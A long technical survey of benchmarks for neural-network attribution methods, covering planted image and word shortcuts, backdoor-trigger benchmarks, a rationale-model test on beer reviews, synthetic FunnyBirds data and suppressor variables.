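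Scores in this test depend heavily on the mask. Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity on a scale where 1 means that two images look identical. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, scored 0.075 with the first mask. With a second mask, which weighted the background by the explainer's own attribution for the same background without the animal, VarGrad scored 0.98, the highest of all the methods. But the second mask is partly made by the explainer under test. An explainer that traced the edges in a picture without running the network would score well, because it would produce much the same pattern on the background with or without the animal.

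This problem can affect the choice between explainers. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) used a network modelled on the one from Adebayo and colleagues, and recommended an explainer called SG-IG-SQ for finding the network's shortcut. In one example, SG-IG-SQ highlighted the blue sky behind an aeroplane, while integrated gradients highlighted both the sky and the aeroplane. If the network used both, integrated gradients gave the better answer.

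Zhou and colleagues' objection has less force against BAM's two main networks. Every object appears equally often in every scene, so the scene doesn't indicate which object is present, and the object network can't exceed 10% accuracy without the object. The objection is stronger against another part of BAM, in which the dog appeared in every image of some scenes and in no images of the others. A network could learn to recognise those scenes without using the dog.

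Yang and Kim varied how many of the ten scenes had dogs, and expected the dog to matter less the more scenes it appeared in. They tested this by removing the dog from the bamboo forest images. Accuracy fell by between 14 and 21 percentage points for networks trained with dogs in one to six scenes, but hardly changed for those trained with dogs in seven or more. So the networks in the first group did use the dog, but the change in its importance looks more like a single drop than a steady decline. The results don't justify ranking the networks within either group by how much they rely on the dog.

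Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers and rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for sale. Participants saw the classifier's predictions together with gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients maps. With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal network and 2 for one trained with misleading backgrounds. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the maps for the second network highlighted an unexpected part of the image, but some still recommended it.

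### Shortcuts made of words

Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in text and kept the original task. They took three datasets (short film-review sentences, full film reviews and comments labelled as toxic or not) and added 20% more examples, each an original text with made-up words inserted and a label set by those words. They used three kinds of shortcut:

- Single token: "#0" means the label is 0, and "#1" means it is 1.
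- Token in context: "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if a third made-up word is also present.
- Ordered pair: both "#0" and "#1" are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

The two-word shortcuts imitate real ones such as "3 out of 10", where "3" alone means nothing. The researchers also inserted single words from the pair into some of the original texts, without changing the labels, to discourage the network from relying on just one of the two words.

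To check that the networks had learned the shortcuts, they trained networks on the mixed data and control networks of the same design on the original data, then tested both on texts that all contained the shortcut. The networks trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7% on every test, and the controls scored 50%. Accuracy on the original task fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so the networks had learned the shortcut alongside the real task. This is closer to how shortcuts occur in practice than training on random labels, which gives a network nothing else to learn.

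The verification is weaker for the two-word shortcuts. Every text in the synthetic test contains both words, so a network that relied on "#0" and "#1" and ignored the context word would also score 100%. Training on texts that contain only one of the words should discourage this, but the reported checks don't show that it succeeded. Deleting the context word and checking whether the output changes would show whether the network relies on it.

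Bastings and colleagues measured each explainer in two ways. Precision at k is the share of the k highest-scoring tokens that belong to the shortcut, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut. Mean rank is how far down the ranking a reader must go, on average, to find all the shortcut's tokens. If a shortcut's two tokens rank first and twelfth, precision at 2 is 0.5 and the rank is 12. The table shows precision at k on the short film-review sentences, for BERT and for an LSTM.

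| Method | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, pair | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients, token baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
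| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The first two rows use the same gradients but turn them into scores differently. A network represents each token as a list of hundreds of numbers, so the gradient for one token is also a list, and the explainer has to reduce it to one score. If a token's gradient is (0.3, −0.3), its length is 0.42 but its mean is 0, because taking the mean lets large effects cancel out. For BERT, precision is almost perfect when the score is the length and less than half when it is the mean.

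The ranking also reverses between the two networks. On ordered pairs, the length of the gradient is best for BERT and gradient × input is poor, while the opposite is true for the LSTM. A method that succeeds on a single token can also fail on two. On the LSTM, gradient × input found every single-token shortcut, but on full film reviews its precision fell to 0.35 for a token in context. Its mean rank there was 212, so a reader would have to check much of a typical review to find both words. On BERT, the length of the gradient had a mean rank of 2, the best possible.

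For integrated gradients, the choice of baseline mattered more than the number of steps. The token baseline in the table is a mask token for BERT and an unknown-word token for the LSTM. On BERT, switching from a zero baseline to the token baseline raised precision on ordered pairs from 0.31 to 0.71, while taking 1,000 steps instead of 100 made almost no difference. The low scores with a zero baseline therefore come from the baseline itself rather than from a poor approximation of the integral. LIME benefited from more samples, especially on long texts, but gained little beyond 1,000.

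Bastings and colleagues recommend using the length of the gradient to find simple word shortcuts in BERT. Its precision was at least 0.87 on all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, which is good evidence for the recommendation within these datasets. Smaller differences in the table deserve less weight, because each result comes from a single trained network and a single run. Gradient length also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a word counted for or against the prediction.

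### Backdoors as planted features

Security researchers also plant features, to study backdoor attacks. In these attacks, the attacker adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some training images and changes their labels to a class the attacker chooses. The trained network behaves normally on clean images but predicts the attacker's class whenever the trigger is present.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, use such networks to test explainers. Their benchmark, BackX, comes with four criteria for a good test:

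- It should leave the explained model unchanged.
- It should avoid off-distribution inputs.
- It should be able to verify the correct attribution.
- Its score should respond to small changes in the attribution.

Many tests meet one of the first two criteria by violating the other. Deleting pixels leaves the model unchanged but produces images unlike those it was trained on. Retraining the model on such images fixes that problem but changes the model. Yang and colleagues gave their own test, BackX, 3.5 points out of 4 and the rival tests between 2 and 3, but they didn't grade the relabelling test of Zhou and colleagues.

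BackX shows that a network uses a planted trigger by comparing its predictions for the same images with and without the trigger. On ImageNet photographs with a half-transparent trigger, a network with a backdoor predicted the attacker's class for 99.8% of images, while a clean network predicted it for almost none. On images without the trigger, the two networks had similar accuracy, 71.7% and 72.4%. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether adding the trigger changes the prediction for a particular image.

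BackX tests an explainer by taking an image with the trigger and replacing the pixels the explainer scores highest with those at the same positions in the clean version. If the explainer found the trigger, the network should stop predicting the attacker's class. BackX measures how often the attack still succeeds and how much of the trigger the chosen pixels cover (trigger recall).

A third score measures how much of the trigger's effect on the logits the repair reverses. Suppose the trigger raises the attacker's class from 2 to 12 and lowers the true class from 10 to 3, and the repair then brings the attacker's class down to 4 and the true class up to 5. The attacker's class has lost 8 of the 10 points it gained, but the true class has recovered only 2 of the 7 it lost. Yang and colleagues measure both changes so that an explainer can't score well by choosing pixels that only disrupt the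 attacker's class. All nine methods they tested were better at lowering the attacker's class than at restoring the true one.

Replacing pixels with clean ones is a sensible removal rule because a fully repaired image is a real photograph. But a partly repaired image contains a broken trigger, which may be unfamiliar to the network, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some distribution shift remains. The explainers also don't use this rule. Integrated gradients typically starts from a black image, so it explains the difference from black, while the test measures the difference from the clean photograph. Using the clean photograph as the baseline would make the test trivial, because every pixel outside the trigger would match the baseline and score zero.

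With visible triggers, gradient and integrated-gradient methods generally did better than class activation maps. Plain gradient methods did best on one set of small photographs, while integrated gradients and its variants did best on traffic signs and were more stable across datasets. Making the trigger more visible did not make it easier to find, unlike in the SHAP results with watermarks.

Some of these results depend on settings. Gradient methods did better when Yang and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores, and class activation maps did better when used to explain probabilities instead of logits. The researchers used BackX both to choose settings for each family and to compare the families, so the results describe tuned methods. For integrated gradients, they report explaining logits in the main text but probabilities in the appendix. They left out LIME, SHAP and occlusion because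 earlier work had found such methods unreliable and slow, so BackX provides no evidence about whether those methods would have found the triggers.

The networks in all these tests are small by current standards. The BERT model has 109 million parameters. Most of the image networks are standard ResNets, and the one that Adebayo and colleagues trained on birds and dogs has only eight layers. More recent work on large language models addresses different questions. For instance, *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, tests whether language models can detect whether a text has a given feature, such as a keyword or more than two commas. Relabelling should work on larger networks too, because the accuracy ceiling holds for a network of any size. The rankings of explainers may change, given how much they changed between BERT and an LSTM.

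### What the proof of use leaves open

High accuracy shows that a network uses the planted feature, but not that it uses nothing else. Suppose a network's logit starts at −4, a watermark adds 8, and the bird in the picture adds something between −3 and 3. The logit is always positive with the watermark and negative without it, so accuracy is 100% even though the logit also depends on the bird.

If the watermark adds 8 to the logit and half the images have it, it adds 4 on average. For a watermarked image in which the bird adds 3, the exact interventional Shapley values are 8 − 4 = 4 for the watermark and 3 for the bird. The attribution percentage is therefore 4/7, or 57%, even though the explanation contains no error. Zhou and colleagues argue that features outside the region can account for at most 5% of errors when accuracy is above 95%. That limits how often those features change the decision,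 but not how much they change the logit. A tester could measure the change in the logit by keeping the watermark and swapping in other birds. Without this check, a score of 69% could reflect a poor explainer, a network that responds to the birds, or both.

Accuracy also can't show which part of the planted region matters. The watermarks in the bird images are the letters "IMG" followed by four random digits. A network might rely only on the "I", and an explainer that highlighted the digits would still get a perfect score.

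All these tests also use inputs known to matter. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that showing people only inputs that contain the fault can create unrealistic expectations, because in practice someone has to find those inputs first. Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects is even harder.

A test with a single decisive feature can't distinguish the targets, because Shapley values, minimal sufficient subsets and necessity all pick out that feature. Using a pair of tokens that the network needs together doesn't help much. Occlusion, Shapley values and the minimal subset all pick out both tokens, so all three have perfect precision at 2.

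A tester could separate the targets by planting two interchangeable features, such as a watermark in the top corner and another in the bottom corner. A network that predicts "cancer" when it sees either one behaves like the max function. On an image with both, occlusion gives each watermark zero, Shapley values give each half the effect, and either watermark is a minimal sufficient subset by itself.

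This design needs stronger proof that the network uses both watermarks, because a network that learned only the top one would be just as accurate on images with both. The tester should therefore include images with a single watermark in the training data, so that they are not off-distribution, and test the network on each kind separately. If the network predicts "cancer" when either watermark appears alone but not when both are absent, it can use each of them.

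## Testing on a network that selects its own input words

Tests with planted features start from something the network is known to use. Camburu and colleagues' 2019 test instead starts from words that a trained network did not use, and checks whether an explainer ranks any of them above a word the network did use.

The model being explained is a rationale model, the kind that Zhou and colleagues tested with planted articles. Lei and colleagues introduced this network in 2016. A selector reads the whole review and gives every word a probability. A predictor then receives only the words with a probability of at least 0.5. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises the selector for choosing many words or scattered ones, but it uses no labels for which words to choose.

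The data consist of about 100,000 BeerAdvocate reviews, with separate ratings for appearance, aroma and palate (how the beer feels in the mouth). Camburu and colleagues trained one network per aspect to predict its rating on a scale from 0 to 1. They planted no artificial signals in the data and left the ratings unchanged.

A word that the predictor never receives can still affect the score, because the selector reads that word and can pass on information about it through its choice of other words.

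### Signals hidden in the selection

Camburu and colleagues give an example of how this could happen:

| Review contains | Words selected | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "very good" | very | 1 |
| "not good" | not | 0.1 |
| "good" without "very" or "not" | good | 0.8 |
| none of these | none | 0.5 |

In the first row, the network selects only "very", but the score also depends on "good", because a review with "very" and no "good" gets 0.5. The selected word has become a code for the whole phrase, which Camburu and colleagues call a handshake between selector and predictor. A tester who assumed that unselected words have no effect would wrongly penalize an explainer that gave credit to "good".

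Other researchers have made the same complaint about rationale models in general. *This Reads Like That* (2023) summarises an argument by Jacovi and Goldberg that training the two parts together can produce "Trojan explanations". The selector may also make the decision itself and signal it through its choice of words, which is also a risk with L2X and INVASE. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) traces both failures to a selector that nobody understands.

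To remove handshakes, Camburu and colleagues feed the selected words back into the network as if they were the whole review. They keep the review only if the selector selects all of them again. On "The movie was very good", the network in the table selects "very". Given "very" alone, it selects nothing, so the filter drops the review.

To see why the filter works, let S(x) be the words selected from review x and P the predictor, so that the network's score is P(S(x)). If we feed in only the selected words, the score is P(S(S(x))). When the selector chooses the same words again, S(S(x)) equals S(x), so the two scores are equal and the selected words are sufficient for the score.

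The filter also drops some harmless reviews. On the second pass, the selector might leave out a "the" at the end of a phrase, which changes the selection but hardly affects the score. Camburu noticed that the two scores were often very close even when the selections differed, so the number of dropped reviews doesn't measure how common handshakes are.

### What counts as an error

The selector may include an irrelevant word such as "the" just to join two useful words, because of the penalty on scattered words. Camburu and colleagues therefore call a selected word clearly relevant only if removing it from the selection changes the predictor's score by at least 0.1, the gap between neighbouring ratings. They drop any review without such a word. Selected words that fail this check never count against an explainer, wherever it ranks them.

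The test then uses three measures:

- Top-word errors: the share of reviews in which the explainer's top word is an unselected one.
- Misranked reviews: the share in which at least one unselected word ranks above a clearly relevant word.
- Misranked words: the number of unselected words above the lowest-ranked clearly relevant word, averaged over all reviews.

One review in the palate test praises the beer's "great mouthfeel and gorgeous lacing" (lacing is the foam left on the glass). The network selected only "gorgeous", which was also clearly relevant. SHAP ranked "mouthfeel", "lacing" and "great" above it, which counts as a top-word error, a misranked review and three misranked words. L2X did not include "gorgeous" in its top five, and LIME gave it almost no weight.

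A person judging these explanations by how sensible they look might well have preferred the wrong answer, since a palate rating should depend on "mouthfeel".

### Results on the beer reviews

The two filters removed most of the data. The third row below combines them.

| | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped because the selection changed | 15.9% | 72.0% | 39.2% |
| Then dropped for lack of a clearly relevant word | 73.2% | 58.0% | 66.5% |
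| Share of original reviews left | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Number of reviews left | 20,508 | 7,621 | 16,494 |
| Selected words per review | 16.9 | 11.2 | 9.1 |
| Clearly relevant words per review | 1.33 | 1.16 | 1.21 |

Camburu and colleagues ran LIME, KernelSHAP and L2X on the reviews that were left.

| Aspect | Measure | LIME | SHAP | L2X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Top-word errors | 4.24% | 4.74% | 6.58% |
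| Appearance | Misranked reviews | 24.39% | 16.81% | 28.85% |
| Appearance | Misranked words | 7.02 | 1.16 | 3.54 |
| Aroma | Top-word errors | 14.79% | 4.24% | 12.95% |
| Aroma | Misranked reviews | 32.08% | 13.53% | 31.61% |
| Aroma | Misranked words | 12.74 | 0.83 | 4.41 |
| Palate | Top-word errors | 2.92% | 2.65% | 12.77% |
| Palate | Misranked reviews | 13.93% | 9.20% | 29.83% |
| Palate | Misranked words | 3.48 | 9.25 (doubtful) | 3.70 |

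At least one of the three figures the paper gives for SHAP on palate must be wrong. It reports that SHAP misranked an average of 9.25 words per review, with a standard deviation of 9.70, and that only 9.20% of reviews had any misranked words. Those reviews would need to average about 100 misranked words each to bring the overall average to 9.25, and the standard deviation would then be at least 29. Camburu's thesis prints the same three figures and repeats in the text that SHAP misranked about nine words. A misplaced decimal point in the average would explain the inconsistency, since 0.925 would be in line with SHAP's other two averages, but that is a guess. The other eight averages in the table are consistent with their standard deviations.

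All three explainers did far better than chance. About nine in ten words in these reviews are unselected, so a random ranking would make a top-word error in roughly 90% of reviews. But LIME's errors on aroma were large. It ranked an average of 12.74 unselected words above a clearly relevant one across all reviews, or about 40 when only the misranked reviews are counted. The same calculation gives 14 for L2X and 6 for SHAP.

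Surprisingly, L2X, the only subset explainer of the three, did worse than SHAP on every measure except the doubtful one. Camburu and colleagues attribute this to its fixed subset size, which they set to the average number of words that human annotators had highlighted: 23 for appearance, 18 for aroma and 13 for palate. The networks selected fewer words than that on average, so L2X often had to include words that the network didn't need. L2X also chooses words without testing them on the explained model, so some of them may merely correlate with words that the model used. The measures may also put L2X at a disadvantage, because they require a ranking, while a subset explainer is designed to return the right set of words in no particular order.

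The paper says LIME and SHAP ran with their default settings for text, but Camburu's thesis says they used 10,000 samples per review. Both report identical error rates, so they presumably describe the same run. Each explainer ran only once.

### Do the unselected words have no effect?

Camburu and colleagues claim more than that the selected words are sufficient. They claim that every unselected word in the remaining reviews has zero contribution to the score. Their argument is that if an unselected word had an effect, removing it would change the score, so if removing all the unselected words changes nothing, none of them had an effect. This doesn't follow, because two effects can cancel out. Here is a network in which they do:

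| Sentiment words in the review | Words selected | Score |
|---|---|---|
| good | good | 0.7 |
| good, crisp | good, crisp | 1.0 |
| good, flat | good, flat | 0.4 |
| good, crisp, flat | good | 0.7 |
| any combination without "good" | none | 0.5 |

On a review with all three words, the network selects only "good". It selects "good" again when given that word alone, so the review passes the first filter. The review also passes the second filter, because removing "good" lowers the predictor's score from 0.7 to 0.5. But removing "crisp" lowers the score to 0.4, and removing "flat" raises it to 1.0, so both unselected words have a larger effect than "good", which the test counts as clearly relevant. Occlusion would correctly rank "crisp" above "good", and the test would record this as a top-word error.

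Such a network is plausible. The penalty on selected words favors dropping a pair of words that cancel out, because this shortens the selection without reducing accuracy.

Camburu makes a weaker claim in the thesis. She proves only that the selected words are sufficient and assumes that the rest are irrelevant, though she warns about cancellation. She expects cancellation to cause wrongful penalties only rarely, but did not measure how often it does. She suggests removing each unselected word separately and dropping the review if the score changes. This check would catch the example above, but it would miss a rule in which "amazing" or "awesome" cancels "horrible" or "awful". When all four words are present, removing any one of them doesn't change the score because the other word in its pair has the same effect.

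The extra check would need about 5.7 million runs of the networks, with between 121 and 137 unselected words per review. That is little compared with the roughly 446 million runs needed to explain the same reviews with LIME at 10,000 samples each.

### Correct explanations that fail

The test can also penalize an explainer that is entirely correct about its own target. Suppose a selector network has learned to copy the film program and is given the review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good". It selects "very" and "good", but not "nice", and returns 0.9. Given only "very" and "good", it selects both again. Without "very" the predictor returns 0.6, and without "good" it returns 0, so both words are clearly relevant.

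A perfect Shapley explainer ranks "good" first, but it ranks the unselected "nice" (0.367) above the clearly relevant "very" (0.117). The review therefore counts as misranked, with one misranked word.

It avoids a top-word error only because the program has a rule for "good" on its own. If we delete that rule, so that "good" without "very" or "nice" returns 0, the network's selection and score for this review stay the same. But the Shapley values become 0.467 for "nice" and 0.217 each for "very" and "good", so the perfect explainer fails on all three measures.

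The test records only which words the predictor received when the input was the full review. Shapley values also depend on partial reviews, where the selector may choose words it did not select from the full one.

Camburu and colleagues say they built the test for subset explainers, and included LIME and SHAP because other researchers were comparing all of these methods directly. The thesis gives the ranking of "nice" above "very" as an example of something the test might penalise. So when SHAP put "mouthfeel" first in the palate review, it may have been wrong, or "mouthfeel" may have raised the score in versions of the review without "gorgeous". The published results can't show which explanation is right.

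The results do suggest that the conflict is uncommon in these reviews. SHAP avoided any misranking in 83% to 91% of them, which would be unlikely if backup words like "nice" were common, unless SHAP's estimates were poor in a way that happened to suit the test. Camburu similarly suggests that SHAP may have done well because the networks select most of their backup words or because the reviews contain few. She proposes running the network on the unselected words alone. If the score differs from the score for an empty review, the unselected words include a backup. In the film review, "nice" alone gives 0.7 instead of 0, so the check would find it.

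This test can penalize an explainer for returning a correct minimal sufficient subset. Suppose the network reads "Tastes good, refreshing", where either sentiment word would do, and selects "Tastes" and "good". The relevance check runs the predictor on "Tastes" alone and counts "good" as clearly relevant because the score drops. But removing "good" from the full review would change nothing, because the selector could choose "refreshing" instead. An explainer that returned {"Tastes", "refreshing"} would be correct but would be penalized for leaving out "good". Running the network on the unselected words wouldn't reveal the problem, because "refreshing" has no effect without "Tastes". The thesis acknowledges this limitation and says that nobody knows how often it arises.

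### How much weight the results can bear

Within these limits, the test has advantages over tests that use planted features. The networks learned an ordinary task from ordinary reviews, and an explainer has to find words that people actually wrote. The test also covers 44,623 reviews without requiring people to judge each explanation.

Testing on a selector network can also catch a mistake that a simple sufficiency check would miss. In "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", the second "amazing" becomes sufficient for the taste score only after the word "smell" is removed. If the network selects the first "amazing" and leaves out the second, the tester knows that it used the first on the full review.

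However, passing the test would not prove much. Each review has only one or two clearly relevant words, so an explainer could rank those first, order the other 140 or so at random, and get a perfect score. The second filter may also make the test easier than normal use, because it keeps only reviews in which a single word changes the predictor's score by at least 0.1. For a network that relies on many weak signals, this filter would remove most reviews.

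Testers should investigate a failure before blaming the explainer. If LIME's top word for an aroma review is unselected, they can remove that word alone and then run the network on the unselected words alone. If neither step affects the score, cancellation and backup words become much less likely, though still possible. Camburu and colleagues didn't report these checks, so their error rates show only how often an explainer disagreed with the network's selection. Most of those disagreements may well be genuine errors, but the claim that the measures penalise an explainer only when it is guaranteed to be wrong is too strong.

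The networks are also old recurrent convolutional networks, and nobody has shown that explainers rank in the same order on modern language models. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) lists several newer designs in which a classifier is trained only on extracted words. Some of these use an attribution method to extract the words, so a tester would have to make sure that the network didn't favour explainers of the same type. Another variant, which *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) attributes to Yu and colleagues, adds a network that tries to predict the label from the unselected words. Training the selector to leave that network nothing useful would discourage the selector from omitting backup words like "nice", which would make the test fairer to Shapley explainers.

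Camburu and colleagues published their tests for others to use and suggested a version for images, in which a network selects patches and then predicts from the picture with the other patches blurred. There is little sign that anyone outside the group has used the tests or tried the image version. The later work on rationale models described here is mostly about whether the selected words can be trusted as an explanation, and doesn't use them to test other explainers.

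## Testing on synthetic data: measured reliance and label relevance

Generating data with a program gives a tester two ways to find the correct explanation. The tester can have the program draw the same bird with and without its beak, run the trained network on both pictures, and record how much its output changes. This measures reliance. The tester can also look up which features the program used to set the label, which gives label relevance. The two can differ for the same network and input, and published benchmarks use both.

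### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses cartoon birds with five parts: a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. Each part comes in several versions, which allows 2,592 combinations, and 50 randomly chosen combinations serve as species. The 50,000 training images and 500 test images vary in viewpoint, lighting and background objects. Because the birds are 3D models, the renderer can leave out a part and show whatever lies behind it.

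A bird without a beak would still be off-distribution for a network that had seen only complete birds. Hesse and colleagues therefore removed up to five parts at random from the birds in half the training images. If the remaining parts fit several species, the network learns to give those species equal probability. This deals with unfamiliar inputs more cleanly than grey patches or blurring, but it also affects what the network learns. Because the network has to recognise a bird from whatever parts are left, training favours learning all of them.

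The benchmark measures reliance by single deletion, removing one part of the bird at a time and recording how far the logit of the bird's species falls. It then adds up the explainer's scores within each part and compares these sums with the drops. The final score is 1/2 + ρ/2, where ρ is the average rank correlation between the drops and the sums. A perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one about 0.5.

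Other checks treat the explanation as a set. A part counts as marked if it gets more than a certain share of the attribution.

- Preservation: if we remove every unmarked part, the prediction should stay the same.
- Deletion: if we remove every marked part, the prediction should change.
- Overlap: the marked parts should cover a set that is enough to identify the species.
- Distractibility: the explainer should not mark a part whose removal lowers the logit by less than 5%.

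The table shows the single-deletion score, then the share of images that passed the preservation check. RISE, one of the explainers, covers the image with many random masks and scores pixels higher if they tend to be visible when the output is high. VGG16 and ResNet-50 are standard image networks, and ViT is a vision transformer.

| Explainer | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 92% | 0.59 / 94% | 0.65 / 86% |
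| Grad-CAM | 0.75 / 97% | 0.55 / 74% | 0.70 / 67% |
| RISE | 0.73 / 73% | 0.56 / 75% | 0.79 / 71% |
| Gradient × input | 0.55 / 71% | 0.54 / 61% | 0.51 / 59% |
| LIME | none / 88% | none / 94% | none / 96% |

RISE's single-deletion score of 0.79 on the transformer was the highest of all 24 combinations of network and explainer, but it corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.58. Hesse and colleagues conclude that explainers tend to find the important areas but can't reliably show how important each one is, or that an attribution map is too simple a summary of the network. Ranking the parts well also doesn't guarantee finding a sufficient set, since the parts RISE marked preserved the transformer's prediction only 71% of the time.

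LIME returns weights, but the researchers reduced its output to a map of important and unimportant pixels. The map doesn't rank the pixels, so LIME has no single-deletion score. Because of this conversion, the researchers entered zero for this measure and one other, and averaged both zeros into LIME's overall score of about 0.3.

The overlap check only partly measures reliance, because its sufficient sets come from the list of species. Suppose the beak and tail together identify a species, and so do the wings and feet. The check uses whichever set best matches the explanation, so an explainer that marked the wings and feet would get a perfect score even if the network used only the beak and tail. The preservation check could catch this mistake, because it runs the network.

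Single deletion also depends on measuring logits rather than probabilities. With 50 random species among 2,592 combinations, the four parts left after a deletion still identify the species 86% to 96% of the time, depending on which part is missing. A network that had learned the task perfectly would therefore usually lose no confidence. Its logit could still fall by different amounts for different parts, but its probabilities might not differ enough to rank them.

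### Outlines, curves and tables

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend the approach to other kinds of data. Their correct score for part j is

gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j).

They apply it to three kinds of input:

- Silhouettes: black-and-white shapes of the FunnyBirds. Some species differed only in colour, so 47 of the 50 remain.
- Time series: the distance from the centre of a bird to each point on its outline, with up to 1,251 steps. To remove a part, the researchers remove it from the picture and trace the outline again.
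- Tables: three features between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.01. The label is positive if 0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) is greater than 0.6. "Removing" a feature means lowering it by one step.

They tested nine explainers, though not all on every kind of data. To compute the similarity score, they scaled both lists to sum to 1 and added up the smaller value for each feature, so identical lists score 1. T-SHAP is a version of SHAP for time series, and LORE derives its scores from rules fitted near the input.

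| Explainer | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP (regions) | – | 0.386 | – |
| T-SHAP (windows) | – | 0.424 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

The gradient's score of 0.980 on tabular data is almost guaranteed. The benchmark measured how much the output changes when a feature moves by 0.01, which is almost exactly the slope divided by 100, so it compared the gradient with an approximation of itself. Most of the other methods instead estimated the effect of moving a feature all the way to zero.

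The difference can be large. Suppose a model returns the weighted sum in the labelling rule, and the input is (0.9, 0.2, 0.2). Lowering each feature by one step gives x₁ about 18% of the credit, because its sine curve is nearly flat near 0.9. Setting each feature to zero gives x₁ 81%. An explainer that computed the second attribution exactly would have a similarity of only 0.37 to the first. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues consider it an advantage that their rule needs no baseline, but the step size plays the same role as a baseline and changes the target just as much.

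KernelSHAP's results may reflect poor estimation. On the time series, it treated each of up to 1,251 steps as a separate feature, and on the silhouettes it used only 25 samples. The ranking of methods also depends on the score. LIME had the lowest similarity on the silhouettes but the highest AUC, at 0.932, while the three gradient-based methods had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.56. The researchers point out that LIME and KernelSHAP first divided the image into segments, which separated the bird from the background. An explainer can get a good AUC from this separation without identifying which part of the bird mattered.

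The time-series network identified species poorly, with an F1 of 0.63. The researchers argue that the test is still valid, and they are right, because removing a part shows what a network relies on equally well whether the network is good or bad. A test based on label relevance, however, loses its justification when the network performs badly.

### When either part is enough

The formula for gⱼ is occlusion with a cleaner way of removing features. Using it as a benchmark therefore means choosing occlusion as the target that attributions should match. Like occlusion, it fails to detect reliance on features that can replace each other.

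Suppose a network computes its logit for a species by adding 10 if the beak or the tail (or both) is present and 1 if the wings are present. It ignores the eyes and feet. A complete bird gets 11.

| Part | Drop when removed alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Beak | 0 | 5 |
| Tail | 0 | 5 |
| Wings | 1 | 1 |
| Eyes | 0 | 0 |
| Feet | 0 | 0 |

The rank correlation between these two columns is zero, so a perfect Shapley explainer gets a single-deletion score of 0.5, no better than random scores. The distractibility check would count the beak and tail as unimportant and penalize an explainer for marking either. It would count only the wings as important, although they contribute a tenth as much as the beak and tail together. If 10 is enough for the network to name the species, {beak} is a correct minimal sufficient subset. An explainer that returned it would pass the preservation check but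 fail the deletion check, because the tail would still be there.

Hesse and colleagues state that single deletion assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately, and that this may not hold for the real network. Training on birds with missing parts makes it more likely that parts can substitute for one another, since the network has to manage without any given part.

Their data would allow a better test. Five parts have only 32 subsets, and the network was trained on birds with any number of parts missing. For each test image, a tester could render all 32 versions and calculate the exact Shapley values of the parts, the effect of deleting each part alone and all the minimal sufficient subsets. This would take 16,000 runs of the network for the whole test set. The tester could then compare each explainer's output with the exact answer for the quantity it is meant to recover,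 although a pixel explainer that uses a black baseline would still remove parts differently from the rendered images.

### A feature the model needs but the label doesn't

Using the data generator to define the correct explanation leads to a different disagreement. Suppose z is either 1 or −1 and determines the label, while d is a disturbance that is −2, 0 or 2 with equal probability, whatever z is. The model receives two features, x₁ = z + d and x₂ = d, and returns x₁ − x₂, which equals z, so it is always right.

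x₂ contains no information about the label, so nobody could do better than 50% with x₂ alone. With x₁ alone, the best possible accuracy is 67%, because a value of 1 could mean that z is 1 and d is 0 or that z is −1 and d is 2. Only x₂ can settle which. A feature like x₂, which has no association with the label but helps a model remove unwanted variation from another feature, is called a suppressor variable.

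On the input (3, 2), the output is 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values all assign 3 to x₁ and −2 to x₂. These attributions correctly describe the model's reliance, since setting x₂ to zero changes the output from 1 to 3. They would pass the tests in both FunnyBirds and the framework for silhouettes, time series and tables.

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) count the −2 as an error. They propose the statistical association property, which allows an explainer to give nonzero scores only to features that are statistically associated with the label. Their medical example is a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model may use age to correct the reading. A doctor who saw a high score for age might wrongly conclude that the disease is more common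 in older patients or that the model is faulty.

They argue that most purposes of explanation need this property. A suppressor would mislead a scientist looking for new risk factors. A high score for a protected attribute might mean only that the model was using it to remove related variation from another feature. Changing a suppressor to get a more favorable prediction would not help the patient.

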